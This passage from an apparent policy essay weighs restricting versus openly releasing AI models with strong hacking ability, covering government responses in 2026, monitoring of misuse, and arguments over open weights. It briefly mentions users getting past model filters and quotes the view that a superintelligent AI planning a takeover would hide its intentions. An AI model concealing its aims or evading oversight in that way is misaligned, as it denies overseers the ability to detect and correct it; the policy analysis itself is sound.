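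Defenders, by contrast, are short of labour. Every organisation has a backlog of known weaknesses it never gets round to fixing, and Saxe hopes that a hundred AI agents per human engineer could eventually clear it. Making a model a reliable tool for that work takes experiments by many people, including junior engineers, students and hobbyists, whom a list of approved partners would leave out. So bans and strict filters hurt defenders more than attackers. Saxe points to Metasploit, a toolkit that both testers and criminals use to attack known flaws. People raised the same fears about it, and he thinks keeping it openly available proved right.

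The return of Fable 5 with a filter that interrupts more ordinary debugging fits Saxe's argument well. His claim about attackers has held up less well, because it relied on a calm that ended with October's rise in break-ins, whatever caused that rise. Agents that clear a defender's backlog can also do a criminal's routine work, as Saxe argued about GLM-5.2. Wider access to a model that finds flaws helps overloaded open-source maintainers only if the model also produces fixes they can trust.

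### What restriction hides

In April, two months before the order, Gomes (2026) raised a different objection in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He argues that when a government restricts access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to informal channels and foreign providers, which are harder for the authorities to monitor, with little gain in safety. If the government also provides monitored, subsidised access, he says, more of the activity stays where it can be audited. He would prefer to let model weights spread widely and build the checks into the chips that run them.

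His evidence shows people get round bans. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. In a Gartner survey of 302 security leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But an employee with a forbidden chatbot is rarely an attacker, and neither example shows whether the visibility lost through a ban outweighs the harm it prevents. The Fable 5 suspension is also a mild case of what he describes, because Opus 4.8 remained available as a supervised alternative.

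Defenders of restriction can reply that even an imperfect restriction stops beginners. The intruder whose files OALABS captured used commercial closed models, though an open model would have complied without objection. Anthropic says it tries to make every bypass either narrow or hard to achieve, and it monitors users to catch those who succeed, as it did with the scientists who got around Claude's restrictions.

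How the two arguments compare depends on how well the monitoring works. Suppose monitoring stops a share m of the people who try to misuse a model before they can attack. After a new restriction, some of these people give up and others switch to an unmonitored open model that serves them equally well. The restriction prevents (number who give up) × (1 − m) attacks, because monitoring would have stopped the rest of that group anyway. It adds (number who switch) × m attacks, because monitoring would have stopped those people if they had stayed.

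If a restriction makes 20 attackers give up and 30 leave for other models, and monitoring would have stopped 10% of their attacks, the restriction prevents 18 attacks and adds 3. If monitoring would have stopped half, it prevents 10 and adds 15. Gomes's objection is therefore strongest against a developer that monitors its users well. The OALABS logs suggest that monitoring was poor in early 2026. If so, the developer would have noticed little of the misuse that a restriction drives elsewhere.

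This reply supports the filters on Fable 5 much better than it supports the June order. A filter leaves most users, and some would-be attackers, on a service that Anthropic can monitor. The order closed that service to everyone, so anyone who still wanted help with an attack had to look for it elsewhere.

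## What governments did with the time in 2026

Governments had the same 143-day head start as Project Glasswing's members, ending around 28 August with the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Officials could use that time to test models, secure public systems and pass laws.

Public bodies did a fair amount in 2026, but most of what they did about open-weight models came after August.

| Measure | Date | State on 28 August |
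|---|---|---|
| American and British testing of open-weight models | Since 2025 | Under way, with several results published |
| US executive order on AI | 2 June | In force, but companies take part voluntarily |
| US order to federal agencies to fix flaws faster | 10 June | Started, with deadlines binding from 7 December |
| Five Eyes warning about AI and hacking | 22 June | Finished, as advice only |
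| House investigation of Chinese models | April to 20 November | Started |
| US bill to promote American open models | Advanced by 6 September | Not passed |
| White House accord with AI companies | 29 September | Not announced |
| US order barring DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | Public in October | Not public |
| Chinese draft export controls on AI models | 16 October | Not announced |
| US rule on remote access to AI chips | November | Not announced |

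### Three days to fix the worst flaws

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June asks companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It also tells several agencies to strengthen American cyber defences, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Orders Agencies to Update Their Vulnerability Management Policies*. Eight days later, one of those agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), ordered federal civilian agencies to fix their most dangerous security flaws within three days. Earlier federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

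CISA's directive sorts flaws by whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, whether CISA lists the flaw as already under attack, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. When CISA applied the scheme to one large agency, about 1% of the flaws needed fixing within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. The second figure may matter as much as the first, because administrators facing record numbers of fixes need to know which ones they can safely put off.

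Accounts differ on what triggers the three-day deadline. Federal News Network reports that three of the four factors are enough, while CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* applies the deadline to flaws that meet all four. If all four are required, the deadline applies only once CISA knows that attackers are exploiting the flaw. An agency would then have longer to fix a flaw that somebody had just learned to exploit with GLM-5.3, because no victim would have come forward yet.

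Agencies had 60 days, until 9 August, to change how they handle ordinary flaws, and 180 days to meet the new deadlines. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (Mondaq, 2026) gives the final date as 7 December, 101 days after GLM-5.3's probable release, and calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of flaws under attack, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could patch that fast.

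Few organisations come close to that speed. CISA officials cited Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% in 2024, and took a median of 43 days to do so. Fixing flaws in three days would be a great improvement, but GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks in less time than that. The directive also doesn't bind state governments, hospitals or water companies.

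CISA's directive is probably the best example of a government using the delay, but it resulted partly from Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview's abilities as well as from the restriction on the model. CISA would still have had a reason to act if Anthropic had announced those abilities and sold the model the same day. Restricting the model gave agencies the summer to prepare before attackers had a downloadable equivalent, and they spent most of it working to meet the directive's deadlines.

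### Warnings and tests

On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action. They expected AI to transform hacking and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years*. They urged organisations to install fixes faster, tighten access to their systems and disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online.

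This advice was sound but not binding. New Zealand's agency went a little further. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* says the agency was using frontier models and working with their developers on guidance for local organisations. Uren took the joint statement as a sign that the agencies no longer thought they could keep hacking ability away from criminals. He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos on their desk, and calls trying to prevent this "an unwinnable battle".

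Testing was further along. UK AISI's July estimate of the lag in hacking ability, though not a forecast, would have been about right as one for exploit-building. But neither Britain nor the United States required anyone to submit an open-weight model for testing before publishing it. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights came out, too late to affect the release.

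### American measures after August

The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) began a joint investigation of Chinese AI models in April and reported on 20 November. The seven-month investigation took longer than Z.ai took to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. The committees' chairmen concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in hacking. They cited as an early warning an attacker's break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

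The committees' recommendations mostly concern which models Americans use. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they would extend the order barring DeepSeek from federal civilian systems by banning Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work, and would remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such rules may reduce the risk of hidden faults or dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they don't stop a criminal from using DeepSeek against a water company. They could also hinder defenders, since a federal contractor whose closed model refused to read attack logs couldn't switch to GLM-5.2 as Hugging Face did.

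The committees also found that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on the price and performance that companies want. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees proposed a national initiative with public computing power and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. A bill to promote American open models was already moving through Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If these efforts succeeded, open models would probably catch up faster, and safeguards on closed models would prevent misuse for less time. In June, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a narrow bypass, so the American government was pursuing two conflicting policies.

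The White House accord of 29 September had little bearing on freely available models. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no Chinese developer signed it.

### China's draft controls

The measure most likely to lengthen the lag came from China. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export freely, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any of three tests:

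- It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or number of users.

One reason the commerce ministry gave for the draft was the risk that non-state groups would misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, fell outside the draft's size limits, and no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold. GLM-5.3 would have needed a licence only because of its rankings or its hacking ability. The draft would also ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

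It is unclear how far the draft would restrict open releases. It exempts technology that is already public and promises automatic licensing for some open-source exports. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The draft's requirement that exporters register transfers of the listed technologies in advance took effect immediately, which gives the government information it can use to decide what to license.

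Companies seem to have responded to the draft within a month. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported on 17 November that Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive hacking ability of their newest models, and that Alibaba had announced its latest Qwen model without publishing the weights. The companies may have had other motives. Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers can use only through its service, and Tencent's chief AI scientist said he expected models to become capable of real harm soon. If the draft did influence three large developers, it did more to slow the spread of hacking ability than any American measure that year, though it came seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

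### Laws take longer than the lag

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced models, in June 2025, about 18 months before it applies in January 2027. With a lag of four to seven months, open models can catch up with the best closed models of the day at least twice in that time. Illinois will require audits from 2028. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

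Parliaments therefore can't write and apply a law in the time a restriction provides. Governments can use that time only if they already have the powers they need. CISA could act in June because it already had authority over federal agencies, and the Commerce Department relied on existing export law against Fable 5. A new law is more useful against later models than against the one that prompted it.

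The European Union already had some rules in place. Özcan and colleagues explain that its voluntary code of practice advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt technical safety measures before release. For open-weight models, the code emphasizes these safeguards and documentation. That emphasis is right, but the code offers little protection from a developer who ignores it.

In Britain, Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill in 2025. In September 2026, *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, by the defence and security institute RUSI, was still urging the government to clarify how its existing investigatory powers apply to open-weight models. Police can ask a company like OpenAI about a suspect's account, but no company holds such records when the suspect runs a model on their own computer. RUSI found that most documented criminal use still involved closed models,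 so Britain may have time to clarify those powers before cases involving open-weight models become routine.

### The argument over open weights

More than a hundred companies backed the July letter against prohibiting open-weight models, according to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He lists OpenAI among them, though weeks after the letter OpenAI's president warned that open models with strong hacking skills would make attacks worse. A company can oppose a ban and still see risks, so not all of the letter's supporters thought open models were safe.

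Anthropic did not sign. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Anthropic supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander calls this ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking ability within a year. Taken literally, the statement would have ruled out GLM-5.3, released the next month. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its cheaper rivals could not publish their models.

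The letter's supporters make an economic case as well as a security one. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that in December the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to these models, citing lower costs across many industries. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that restrictions threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security, and that users need tools no single company or government controls. Cato does not say what should happen if an open model could help someone make a weapon, the case that most worries people who favour limits.

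Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model in stages as they show that it is safe. Developers could release a weak model to the public immediately but would restrict a stronger one until evaluators had credible evidence that its risks were manageable. This would be better than having to choose between publishing everything and banning publication. But it requires developers to accept the evaluators' verdicts, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. Licence terms don't solve this either. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used one.

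Export controls could make some developers comply, but only before they publish their models' weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that the controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The American rule announced in November follows this logic by trying to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through foreign data centres, which may slow future models. Requiring a licence to publish weights in the United States would face another obstacle, because the constitution might protect weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

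### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander is neutral on open weights and thinks they probably won't last, but he advises people worried about AI not to campaign against them yet. He thinks the public resists preparing for a disaster but readily accepts strict measures after a small one. He argues that campaigning early uses up goodwill that should be saved for dangers where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

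Alexander argues that a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready to succeed, but that hacking would give governments and defenders time to respond. Criminals would do billions of dollars of damage, and then either governments would ban open-weight models or defenders would learn to cope by using AI themselves. He doesn't expect the internet to collapse while governments do nothing.

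The autumn of 2026 partly tested this prediction. The October attacks caused losses on roughly the scale Alexander described, but by early December the United States had not banned open-weight models, and Congress had been trying to promote American ones. He could answer that a few weeks is too short, and that nobody had shown that an open model caused the largest losses. The second answer reveals a weakness in his argument, because a disaster produces the right reaction only if people can tell what caused it, and an attacker's private copy of a model may leave no trace.

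Governments also made some preparations without waiting for a disaster. CISA shortened its patching deadlines in June, and China cited possible misuse when it proposed its controls, six days before the attacks were named Black October. CISA's order burdened mostly the government itself, and China's proposal protects Chinese technology as well as security, so neither had to overcome the kind of opposition Alexander expects.

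Biological attacks are a harder case. Alexander points out that the median known biological attack by a non-state group killed no one, and that agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly long before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. A mailing that kills two people instead of one would then be enough to make governments act.

This reasoning suits agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, better than contagious diseases. Anthrax kills only people the attack reaches, so a slightly better attack kills slightly more of them. With a contagious virus, one mistake by the attacker can be the difference between infecting nobody and infecting millions. The first successful AI-assisted attack could therefore be the catastrophe, preceded only by failures nobody noticed. A median of zero deaths is a poor guide to how bad the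 worst attack could be.

Alexander concedes a different objection, that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that none may happen between the small increase in danger and the large one. If attempts come at random at an average of r a year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−rT). With one attempt every two years and a one-year interval, the chance is 39%. With two attempts a year, it is 86%. Alexander still thinks he is probably right, because he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly.

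But governments also need time to act on the warning. If they need six months, the attempt has to come in the first half of that year. The chance of a useful warning then falls to 22% with one attempt every two years, and to 63% with two a year. If they need 18 months, as New York did to put its law into force, the warning always comes too late. Governments can move much faster in an emergency, but a ban would not remove copies of a model attackers had already downloaded.

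Özcan and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Alexander. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. Their argument is stronger for contagious diseases, but Alexander's is stronger for hacking, because victims can recover from most individual break-ins and defenders learn from them.

Alexander's concern about political capital also matters less in biology. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile respirators without fighting the companies that signed the July letter, and he supports policies that are good on other grounds even if they hurt open models. The narrow ban that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed on publishing expert virology models would meet more resistance, and it can work only if governments adopt it before such a model is public.
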